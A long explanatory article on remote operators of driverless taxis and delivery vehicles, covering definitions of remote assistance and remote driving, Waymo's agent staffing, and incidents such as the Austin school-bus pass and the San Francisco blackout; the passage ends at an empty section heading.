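# Remote operators of driverless vehicles and delivery pods

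## Why driverless vehicles still need remote staff, and what the staff do

Driverless taxis and delivery vehicles run on public roads. People in control rooms, sometimes in another state, help the vehicles when the software cannot carry on alone. This work is called remote operation, and the people who do it are called remote operators.

For example, a driverless taxi carrying a passenger might detect a dark shape across its lane. Its software cannot identify the shape as a shadow, a patch of fresh tar or something solid, so the taxi stops and sends a request to the control room with its camera pictures. An employee there recognises the shadow of a crane and clicks a button to confirm that the lane is clear, without steering, braking or accelerating the taxi. The taxi then drives on.

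### What the vehicle can do alone

A driverless vehicle's automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that drive it. The term comes from J3016, a standard in which SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, classifies its own system as Level 4. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a Level 4 system handles all the driving, but only within a restricted area or set of conditions, and should stop safely without a driver's help if something fails.

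"All the driving" here means what J3016 calls the dynamic driving task. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) lists its parts as steering, braking and accelerating, watching for objects and events and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle conspicuous when necessary. The task does not include choosing the destination or the route.

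No company's automated driving system (ADS) can drive everywhere. Developers build each system for certain roads, speeds, weather and hours, which make up its operational design domain (ODD). A company can shrink the ODD as well as enlarge it. Between 1 October and 9 November 2026, Waymo's taxis had eleven incidents with closed freeway lanes, none of which led to a collision or an injury, according to the recall documents that Rivers (2026) summarises in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California barred the company from its freeways, and Waymo then dropped freeway trips across the country. Removing freeways from the ODD is the only remedy so far.

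When the ADS reaches the edge of its domain mid-trip, it has to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. According to Shi and colleagues, Germany's Road Traffic Act requires this if the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, if it reaches the limits of the system or the boundary of its licensed area, or if a technical fault occurs. The vehicle must also alert a person and send them the necessary information. Stopping lowers the immediate risk, but it leaves a passenger short of the destination and possibly a car standing in a traffic lane.

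### What the software leaves to people

Some scenes defeat the software. Shi and colleagues start from a point on which researchers and companies agree, that current systems cannot manage every traffic situation a human driver can. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, lists the sort of thing that may end up on a remote operator's screen:

- a road sign or traffic signal with an unusual appearance
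- ambiguous hand gestures from somebody directing traffic
- the question of whose turn it is at a one-lane bridge, or at a busy four-way stop
- a construction zone or emergency scene that has just appeared
- a shape that might be a person or might be an optical effect
- a blocked lane, where the only way round is through the oncoming one.

These situations are difficult for different reasons. An optical effect is a perception problem. With the blocked lane, the software may perceive everything correctly but lack the authority to break an ordinary traffic rule, so better cameras would not help. Koopman lists these as tasks that an operator might perform, depending on the company. The list shows the range of requests but not how often each one comes up. Hand gestures, at least, have caused problems in practice, since one of the two recalls that Rivers reports concerns Waymo vehicles that failed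 to stay stopped for police hand signals.

A stopped vehicle also has to get moving again, and the ADS would normally have resolved the difficulty itself if it could. Koopman argues in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* that a system within its intended conditions should never get stuck, so a stuck vehicle has either been forced out of those conditions or has a gap in its design. In both cases it makes sense for a person to look before the vehicle moves. Under German rules, after a minimal risk manoeuvre the responsible person must find out what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary before the vehicle may leave that state. This check matters most after a collision, when a person could be lying under the vehicle, where it has no good sensors.

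Remote staff also do the work a taxi driver does besides driving. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, has published its own list of remote work, which Koopman reproduces. Besides driving, monitoring, dispatching and assistance, it includes three tasks that involve no control of the vehicle: customer support, dealings with authorities such as police and firefighters, and support for other road users. A passenger may have a problem that the vehicle cannot handle. Police officers at a crash need somebody to talk to. If a departing passenger leaves a door open, somebody has to send a person to shut it.

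Shi and colleagues call remote operation a bridging technology, meaning that it is used until the software improves. That seems right for helping vehicles that are stuck or facing puzzling scenes, since these situations should become rarer. It fits the rest of the work less well, because a police officer at a crash scene will want to speak to a person however well the vehicle drives.

An employee in the vehicle could do all of these jobs, and usually does during testing, but can serve only that vehicle. Koopman notes that a remote operator might oversee several, and that companies' promises of lower costs rely on this.

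### Monitoring, assistance, intervention and driving

Writers have used inconsistent terms for how remote operators affect a vehicle's movement. Shi and colleagues found that one document used "remote management" to cover remote driving, monitoring and assistance, while another used it for everything except driving. J3016 avoids the word "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently. Four terms are enough to describe what the operators do.

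*Remote monitoring* means watching a vehicle's data and video without acting on its movement. Shi and colleagues do not treat it as a separate category. They argue that a person can monitor well only with a purpose, knowing what to look for and how to react, so monitoring is part of another job.

SAE J3016 defines *remote assistance* as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle when its automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The ADS keeps driving the vehicle throughout. For example, a remote worker might click to confirm that a crane's shadow is not an obstacle.

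J3016 defines *remote driving* as a remote driver performing some or all of the dynamic driving task in real time, by braking, steering, accelerating or changing gear. The remote driver may do this for a whole trip or only for the stretch that the ADS cannot manage. J3016 allows the remote driver to sit inside the vehicle, if they are out of the driver's seat and do not use the built-in controls, but most later definitions put the driver outside.

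*Remote intervention* is a more recent addition, which Shi and colleagues take from earlier work by Wolf, a co-author. It means overriding the ADS without steering the vehicle, most obviously by ordering a safe stop, but also by releasing a stationary vehicle to set off, switching the ADS off, sounding the horn or flashing the lights. *Automated Driving Roles*, a Newly Possible glossary that compares terms across standards, also has a separate entry for a person who does this work, supplying commands within a defined function.

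### Where the operator's input enters the software

Most of the argument in this field is about where assistance ends and driving begins. Shi and colleagues think the distinction depends on what happens in the vehicle, not on whether the remote operator uses a steering wheel and pedals or a mouse.

Driving software commonly works in three stages. At the "sense" stage, it uses data from cameras and laser scanners to locate the vehicle, detect the objects around it and predict where they will go. At the "plan" stage, it chooses an action, such as waiting or overtaking, then a collision-free path, then a speed for each part of the path. At the "act" stage, a controller turns the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

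A remote operator's input can enter at any of these stages, and the stage determines the kind of remote operation. An operator who tells the vehicle that a dark shape is only a shadow gives input at "sense". One who approves overtaking a parked lorry, or uses a mouse to mark waypoints for the vehicle to follow, gives input at "plan". All of these are remote assistance, because the ADS still has to turn the input into movement. An operator who sends a steering angle straight to the controller or the actuators gives input at "act" and is driving the vehicle.

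Shi and colleagues test the distinction between remote assistance and remote driving on a difficult case. A vehicle cannot identify something ahead, which is actually a shadow or a road marking, and needs the operator to indicate only whether it is safe to drive over. The operator has a steering wheel and pedals. If the operator holds the wheel straight and presses the accelerator, software on the vehicle registers only that the object is safe to drive over, whereas turning the wheel to go round it registers that it is not. The vehicle's wheels do not follow the operator's steering wheel in either case. The ADS uses that information to make and carry out its own plan, which makes this remote assistance, even though it would look like driving to someone watching the operator's hands. Conversely, a person could drive remotely with a mouse if the vehicle passed the mouse's movements directly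 to its steering.

Nobody can apply the criterion just by visiting a control room, because an inspector would need to know how the vehicle's software treats each input, and the company has that information. The criterion also assumes that the stages are separate. A single neural network that goes from camera images to a planned path combines "sense" and "plan", but this matters little because the criterion needs only the boundary between "plan" and "act".

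Remote intervention is harder to classify as either driving or assistance. Shi and colleagues count it as assistance when an operator notices a defect and deactivates the vehicle. That works if the operator orders a stop and the ADS plans the braking. A stop command wired directly to the brakes would strictly count as driving under their criterion, although someone who presses one button once is hardly a driver in the ordinary sense. The separate term "remote intervention" is useful for such commands.

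Koopman's test is whether the operator's decision can hurt somebody, and he too thinks the steering wheel is the wrong thing to look at. He holds that advice can hurt somebody, which the industry disputes. The account by Shi and colleagues shows how this could happen. Normally the ADS can verify the operator's input, replan or override it, and German law requires the vehicle to refuse a manoeuvre that might endanger a person. But the employee who cleared the shadow told the ADS to proceed despite an object it had detected. Shi and colleagues warn that such input may lead the system to ignore the object, and that its collision avoidance is then no longer reliable. They treat the vehicle as outside its ODD at that point and require the operator to monitor it continuously. Inside the ODD, watching the vehicle complete the manoeuvre is voluntary. If the dark shape had been a person in dark clothes,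 the operator's click would have overruled the detection that might have prevented a collision.

### Six roles

Koopman and the journalist Junko Yoshida want to drop the choice between "driver" and "assistant". In *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*, Yoshida reports Koopman's view that everybody in the control room is "a little bit of a driver". Koopman instead sets out six roles, each with a remote and an on-site version, for a total of twelve categories. The table gives one remote task for each role.

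| Role | What the person does | Example of a remote task |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Keeps continuous control of at least one part of the driving | Steers the vehicle from a desk |
| Supervisor | Watches continuously and steps in when necessary | Presses a stop button as a dangerous situation develops |
| Decider | Answers a specific question from the ADS | Says whether a traffic light is red or green |
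| Responder | Deals with an incident that the system cannot handle | Works out how a stuck vehicle can get free |
| Standby | Stays available to take up another role | Waits in a call-centre pool for the next request |
| Maintainer | Diagnoses faults and keeps the vehicle fit for use | Judges, after a fault warning, whether the trip must end at once |

Koopman calls the remote driver an Operator and divides remote assistance into two roles. A Decider handles questions with definite answers, such as whether it is safe to drive over an object in the road. A Responder handles open-ended problems about what to do next, and may have to call an ambulance or send out a crew. The two roles plausibly call for different training, and calling both workers "assistants" obscures this difference.

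One person can hold several roles and switch between them quickly. The employee in the opening scene was on Standby until the request arrived and became a Decider when they opened it. Under Shi and colleagues' monitoring rule, the employee should then have acted as a Supervisor while the taxi crossed the shadow.

Koopman points out that SAE levels cover little of this. They divide the dynamic driving task between a driver and the automation, whereas his roles describe the jobs people do to keep a service running. A Level 4 robotaxi service may use nearly all of those roles.

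### Who has to notice the problem

The difference between the Decider and the Supervisor matters a great deal for safety. In Koopman's distinction, a Decider relies on the automation to detect that something is wrong and send a request, while a Supervisor has to notice the problem themselves.

If the vehicle stands still until a Decider answers, the danger is a wrong answer. A slow one wastes time and may block a street, but the vehicle does not hit anything while it waits. A vehicle under a Supervisor keeps moving unless the person stops it, so a moment's inattention or a delay on the data link can cause a crash. Koopman adds that people who have had nothing to do for a long time react more slowly when the automation goes wrong. One Decider can also serve many vehicles, because their requests can queue, whereas a Supervisor has to catch every error and so can watch only a limited number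 of moving vehicles at once.

This may often make the Decider the safer arrangement as well as the cheaper one. But it works only if the software detects that it has a problem and then waits for the answer, and the software has failed at both.

In San Francisco, a robotaxi run by Cruise failed to wait for a response from the company's remote operations centre in Arizona. Koopman recounts that the vehicle struck a pedestrian, who was trapped underneath, and alerted the centre. The software had misdiagnosed the type of crash, and it began to pull over to the side of the road before anyone replied, dragging the pedestrian some 20 feet (6 metres). The remote staff had no chance to prevent this. Koopman also considers what would have happened if the vehicle had waited, but an operator had missed the signs of a person underneath and told it to pull over. The pedestrian would have been no better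 off, so the benefit of waiting depends on the operator's judgement.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, describes a possible failure to recognise a problem. Waymo's vehicles might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The filing says this could happen because the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or because it did not recognise the construction zone. In the second case, the software would not request help, so a Decider would not know about the problem. A Supervisor watching the video might have noticed the cones.

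### How large the fleets are

The best public counts of Waymo's vehicles come from its recalls. Waymo owns every vehicle that the June 2026 recall might affect, and it identified them by their driverless capabilities and software, according to the NHTSA filing. A recall of software that all of them run is therefore close to a full count of the fleet. NHTSA's letter acknowledging that recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), gives the number as 3,871, all with the fifth generation of Waymo's ADS. An earlier recall of fifth-generation vehicles, over stopped school buses, covered 3,067, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The newest figure is 4,488, which Rivers gives for both of the November 2026 recalls and takes to be the entire driverless fleet. It also includes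 the sixth generation, so part of the rise since June may come from counting both generations.

China's fleets are roughly similar in size. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock exchange filing *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Robotaxis are not always driverless, though. In Zagreb, Pony.ai opened its service in April but began trips with nobody at the wheel only in September, for invited passengers. Its competitor WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. For Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the search company Baidu, the available figure is distance driven, which was about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter of 2026, or some 370,000 a day, as 杨 reports in *百度Q3财报*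 (2026).

In fleets this large, the choice of role greatly affects how many staff a company needs. If Waymo gave each of its 4,488 vehicles its own Supervisor, putting the whole fleet on the road would require as many people on duty as a taxi company needs drivers for a fleet of the same size. But a staff member who answers requests can serve many vehicles in turn.

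## Waymo: remote staff who answer the vehicle's questions

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents wait in a pool for a vehicle to send a question, rather than watching the vehicles, and return to the pool after answering.

Other American companies describe similar arrangements. Remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, advise a lorry much as a dispatcher advises a human driver, as Interiano explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), a reply to questions from the US senator Edward Markey. In Waymo's letter to Markey, Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations and a former navy pilot, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers. He writes that dispatchers follow a flight from beginning to end, whereas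 a Waymo agent usually spends only seconds on a request before taking one from another vehicle.

### One request, step by step

When the ADS encounters an ambiguous scene and more context might help, it contacts remote assistance. McNamara says it sometimes does this even when it could confidently continue alone. Waymo's system then looks for an available agent with the right certificate. Agents take a test for each type of request, and their accounts give access only to the tools for the types they have passed.

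McNamara does not describe what appears on the agent's screen. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, the staff's tool shows the sights and sounds the ADS detects and its planned next action, according to Zoox's reply to Markey. Darcyne Foldenauer, director of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), gives an example in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary lines lead onto the shoulder, where the vehicle may not normally drive. The vehicle sends data from its cameras and other sensors to an assistant, who reviews the data and replies that the vehicle may proceed. The vehicle then follows the lines around the construction.

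Waymo's agents handle anything from checking whether a car is empty and clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission and the agent's thinking time. The ADS keeps control of the vehicle and keeps working on the question while it waits, and McNamara says that it settles the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

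When an answer arrives, the ADS can use it, delay acting on it or reject it. McNamara gives the example of a vehicle that delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to enter the path. Once the road was clear, the vehicle backed up to make room, then rejoined the road when the agent proposed it. If the connection fails, the vehicle should drive on to a suitable place and pull over.

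Waymo logs every interaction and grades its agents on correctness and handling time. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses the certificate and has to retrain. The two measures can conflict. Koopman imagines a fatal accident in which a badly paid agent clicks "proceed" because a call-centre timer is running down. Waymo's rules on mistakes give its agents a strong reason to be careful, but McNamara does not say how much weight the company gives speed relative to accuracy.

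In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance sites. It confirmed that Waymo's practice follows the AVSC's guidance and considered whether the work counts as assistance or driving. McNamara reports no figure from the audit for how often the agents answer correctly.

### How much staff time each ride gets

Seventy agents for 3,000 vehicles is about 43 vehicles per agent. This overstates how many moving vehicles each agent supports, since some of the fleet is always parked or charging. Rides are a better measure. Waymo was providing more than 400,000 a week, and 70 agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week. That allows at most about 106 seconds of an agent's time per ride, and the true figure must be lower because agents spend part of each shift waiting. McNamara treats the number of requests as a trade secret, so an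 estimate like this is about as close as an outsider can get.

The February count appears to be the latest that Waymo has published. At the same ratio, November's 4,488 vehicles would need about 105 agents on duty. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports a fleet target that would need about 470. McNamara writes that Waymo expects to need fewer agents because better software has materially reduced the number of requests per mile. The ratio is also an average, so it doesn't show surges like the one during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

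About half the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines. The most senior belong to an event response team, which is based entirely in the United States. Its members respond to collisions, talk to the police and the passenger, collect the data that regulators require and arrange towing. In Koopman's terms they are Responders, while the other agents are mostly Deciders. The 70 people on duty include both groups, so fewer than 70 are free to answer a vehicle's ordinary questions.

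### Whether an agent can move the vehicle

McNamara writes that Waymo has never used remote drivers and that nobody in a control room can start driving one of its vehicles.

Waymo has, however, built one tool for moving a stopped vehicle. If a vehicle has stopped on a fast road, in the lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained member of the event response team can prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph (3 km/h), at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the traffic lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

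This counts as remote driving under Shi and colleagues' criterion if the speed and steering angle go straight to the controller. A fixed speed and angle leave the ADS little to plan, which makes the tool look more like driving. McNamara does not say whether the vehicle could still brake for an obstacle while it moved. By having the tool, Waymo also concedes that advice may not be enough when a vehicle is stopped in freeway traffic and its software cannot get it out.

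### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. It was light, the weather was clear and the road was dry. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers in both directions on an undivided street to stop for these signals and stay stopped.

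A school bus was loading students when an empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way became the first to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo vehicle asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane to the right of the Waymo vehicle. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo vehicle then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

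The ADS had behaved correctly until it received the agent's answer. It had stopped when other drivers had not, and the answer gave it a reason to go. The agent was in Michigan, so distance overseas does not explain the error, and neither does darkness or bad weather. The NTSB has not offered an explanation. The agent may have seen a poor or outdated picture, or may have taken the passing cars as a sign that the bus had finished loading. The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so the ADS could not tell from a single "No" which one the agent was answering.

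Waymo had already tried to fix its vehicles' behaviour around school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes vehicles that stopped for a bus and then moved off before it had switched off its lights or folded its stop arm. All the affected vehicles had the new software by the time Waymo filed the report on 10 December 2025, a month before the incident on East Oltorf Street. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The agent's answer accounts for one of these violations, but blaming remote staff for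 the rest would require evidence that the vehicles had sent them questions.

The NTSB's account, released on 3 March 2026, is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 at the earliest. He also observes that many of the reports come from Austin because the school district's buses carry enforcement cameras. In Atlanta, reports depend on somebody happening to see a robotaxi pass a bus. If remote agents' mistakes come to light in the same way, outsiders will mostly learn of those recorded by cameras that Waymo does not own.

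### The collision in Santa Monica

Eleven days later, on 23 January, a Waymo vehicle hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger and was driving at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph school zone. The girl got out of the last car in a queue and crossed quickly between that car and the SUV in front of it. The Waymo vehicle braked but struck her near its front right headlight, then stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

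NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes no involvement by a remote agent before the impact. An agent probably could not have helped, because the encounter was too short for the vehicle to ask a question and get an answer. McNamara says that, in general, such requests are not meant to help a vehicle avoid a collision in real time.

Afterwards an agent, again in Novi, called 911 and later gave the vehicle directions to move to the kerb north of the crash site, where it stayed until the police arrived. The vehicle could not have made the call or left the traffic lane on its own.

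In Santa Monica the vehicle stood still until it received directions, which was also better than in the Cruise crash, where the vehicle moved before anyone had replied. That sequence may not be guaranteed, though. McNamara writes that a collision alert should reach an agent in about 100 milliseconds, but that the ADS is designed to pull over "with or without this confirmation". Waymo presumably has some way of checking for a person underneath before the vehicle moves, but McNamara does not describe one.

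### Whether advice is safety-critical

The AVSC and Waymo hold that remote driving is safety-critical and remote assistance is not. The vehicle can drive or stop without an answer from the remote agent. Nobody in the control room is responsible for noticing danger and stepping in, so a slow or distracted agent delays the vehicle rather than causing a crash. Aurora requires its lorries to be designed to stay safe if a request gets no response, for example by pulling off the freeway.

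Wrong answers are harder to handle than missing ones, and the companies rely on the ADS to check what it receives. Zoox told Markey that even if an agent's picture is out of date, its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, says that its ADS must validate every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. If these checks work as described, a wrong answer can cause an accident only if the software also fails to catch it.

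Koopman told AutoVision News that the AVSC's guidance was "both useful and timely" and that it leaves full responsibility for safety with the vehicle. In his own essay, he argues that this division of responsibility does not work, because the remote staff's advice changes what the vehicle does. His main example is a Waymo robotaxi that drove through a red light in January 2024 on an incorrect command from a remote operator. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the vehicle entering the junction. Nobody reported an injury. The Austin incident is a second, better documented case of the same kind. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, draws the same conclusion from the Austin incident and says it casts doubt on the companies' assurances.

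In both cases, the ADS checked the wrong answer and failed to reject it. There is reason to expect this in general, given why the vehicle asks for help.

In McNamara's example, the agent suggested a path and the vehicle's own sensors detected a cyclist heading into it. The ADS could overrule the suggestion because it had good evidence about the cyclist that did not come from the agent. In Austin, the agent's answer was about the signals, which the ADS could not classify with high confidence. To reject the "No", the ADS would have had to give its own reading of the signals more weight than the agent's, and if its confidence in that reading had been high enough, it would have had little need to send the question.

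Some invented numbers show how strong this effect is. Suppose the ADS estimates a 90 per cent chance that a bus's signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 99 times out of 100. If the agent says "No", Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, lowers that chance to about 8 per cent. Even an initial estimate of 99 per cent would fall to 50 per cent. The more reliable the agents usually are, the more sensible it is for the software to rely on their answers, even when an answer is wrong.

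This calculation assumes that the agent and the ADS make their mistakes independently, and they may not. The agent sees the scene through the vehicle's cameras, so glare or an awkward angle that causes a software error could also mislead the agent. The agent's "No" would then be weaker evidence than calculated.

However, the ADS does not have to act on the more probable answer. An 8 per cent chance of driving past children boarding a bus is far too high, and waiting another minute does little harm. A designer could require a second agent to agree before the vehicle passes anything that might be a school bus, or could have it wait until the bus moves. The companies' claim that the ADS rejects dangerous advice would be much more convincing if they described rules like these. McNamara says that Waymo validates, for every software release, that the system refuses unsafe paths. But an agent who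 wrongly answers "No" to a question about a school bus is not proposing a path, and software that accepts the answer cannot detect the danger.

When a remote agent clears an object that the ADS has detected, Shi and colleagues no longer trust the ADS to avoid a collision and want the agent to keep watching. At Waymo, the agent returns to the pool once the ADS has the advice and proceeds. If any of Waymo's requests involve clearing a detected object, the agent may already be helping another vehicle when the first one reaches the object.

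The Austin answer was probably less drastic, because the ADS presumably still detected the bus and would have braked for a child in front of it. But in Santa Monica, the ADS was working normally at low speed and braked, yet it still hit a child who came out from between stopped vehicles. Drivers have to stop for school buses because braking at the last moment is not always enough. An agent who wrongly lifts that requirement removes a protection that collision avoidance cannot fully replace.

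Koopman's argument is more convincing on wrong answers. The industry's case is sound on speed, since the Austin vehicle was standing still and the agent could have taken a full minute to look at the bus without putting anyone at risk. But a wrong answer can be dangerous even when there is no hurry. Waymo seems to recognise this, since a company would hardly withdraw an agent's certificate immediately over a mistake that could not matter.

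How much the agents' mistakes matter depends on how often they make them, which nobody outside the company knows. Suppose one ride in ten led to an answer that affected the driving, and agents were right 99.9 per cent of the time. With 400,000 rides a week, there would be 40 wrong answers every week. Most would be harmless, causing a needless detour, for example. Markey asked for details of every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. McNamara declined to provide incident-level logs, saying they are confidential business information, but pointed out that Waymo lets the public read the narratives in its collision reports to NHTSA. Those reports might not include an incident like the one in Austin, where nothing collided.

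### When the vehicle does not ask

All of this depends on the vehicle sending a request. Koopman said in AutoVision News that remote assistance becomes a safety problem when a vehicle should call but doesn't, and "is driving confused without realizing it". Waymo's trouble on freeways in 2026 looks like an example.

Waymo vehicles near Phoenix drove past signs warning of ramp closures and into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 18 May, seven Waymo vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure. One passenger said that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving while the company looked for the causes, according to the recall report published by NHTSA (2026). Waymo recalled the software in June.

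After eight more incidents in closed lanes in the autumn, Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce its vehicles' exposure to such closures (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three vehicles entered lanes that workers had closed with cones on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

The next day, a Waymo vehicle tried to pass a police "traffic break" on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back so crews can clear the road ahead. Rivers reports that the vehicle moved onto the shoulder to get by before the police blocked it.

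California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the DMV's spokesman called the vehicles' repeated entries into active construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the entries had continued after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

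Neither the DMV's statement, as KQED reports it, nor the recall documents, as Rivers and Wilkins summarise them, mention remote staff, so some of the vehicles may have requested help and got a bad answer, or driven on while they waited for one. But a vehicle that failed to recognise a construction zone, as Waymo's June filing describes, would have had no reason to request help with it. Training agents better or hiring more of them would not fix that, since Waymo's agents do not watch vehicles that have not called.

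A collision on an ordinary street led to one of the November recalls. A Waymo vehicle was following an officer's directions at a junction when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there. The recall concerns vehicles that did not stay stopped in such situations, and Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. Again, the report does not say whether the vehicle had contacted an agent.

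These cases also complicate Waymo's claim that its vehicles need less and less help. Engineers have to decide how uncertain the ADS must be before it sends a request. A low threshold gives agents many needless questions, while a high one lets the company employ fewer agents but means the vehicle makes more mistakes without asking for help. A fall in requests per mile could therefore mean that the software interprets more scenes correctly, or only that it classifies fewer scenes as uncertain. To tell which, one would have to compare the number of requests with the number of mistakes vehicles made without sending one, and Waymo publishes no such comparison.

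Waymo must show that its vehicles can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they can return to California's freeways, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Meanwhile, it plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car, who can see traffic cones even if the ADS has not detected them.

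## San Francisco and Wuhan: when a whole fleet stops at once

A shared pool of agents works because vehicles rarely all need help at once. On 20 December 2025, hundreds of Waymo's vehicles in San Francisco encountered the same blackout, and the agents could not keep up.

### The blackout of 20 December

A fire at a PG&E substation had cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark on major roads. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, stopping and then taking their turn. They usually do this without help, but sometimes a vehicle requests confirmation from remote assistance before it goes. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

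Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services in the state. Some signals had failed by noon, but the vehicles had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal and the agents fell behind. A vehicle that has asked about a dark signal waits for an agent to respond, so slow answers left vehicles standing at junctions. This is stricter than McNamara's general account, in which the ADS usually settles the question before an agent does. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park its vehicles or call them back to the depot. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

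The city's records suggest that the trouble started earlier. They appear in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency management departments. Firefighters who reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo vehicle blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews. Dispatchers were calling Waymo's first-responder phone line from about 3 p.m. A backlog that began at 5 p.m. doesn't explain either event, so at least some vehicles must have been in the way for other reasons.

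The disruption got worse after 5 p.m. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 met a disabled Waymo vehicle and arrived 40 minutes late. City staff first called Waymo about the vehicle at 5:28 and called again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would come. Meanwhile, another Waymo vehicle was blocking Grant Avenue, in the path of a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. Stationary Waymo vehicles also delayed at least seven of the city's public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes. Most reports reached the city between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension did not clear the streets, presumably because vehicles returning to a depot still had to cross intersections where the traffic signals were out.

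### How much the numbers reveal

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company withheld the figure at a conference with the commission on 9 January. Waymo released it three weeks later. The 829 vehicles that had driven in the area averaged almost two stops each. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, or SFCTA, writes that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, apparently mistaking stops for vehicles.

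The figure is a poor measure of how badly the vehicles blocked the streets. It counts a two-minute wait in a traffic jam the same as half an hour in the middle of a junction. Waymo also did not publish the count for a normal Saturday. In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the vehicle in the remaining cases, up to 64 in all, and some of those vehicles were parked out of the flow of traffic. Waymo knew of two vehicles that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four such incidents.

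SFMTA, the city's transportation agency, counted 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. It considers 42 an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

### The telephone line and the hearing

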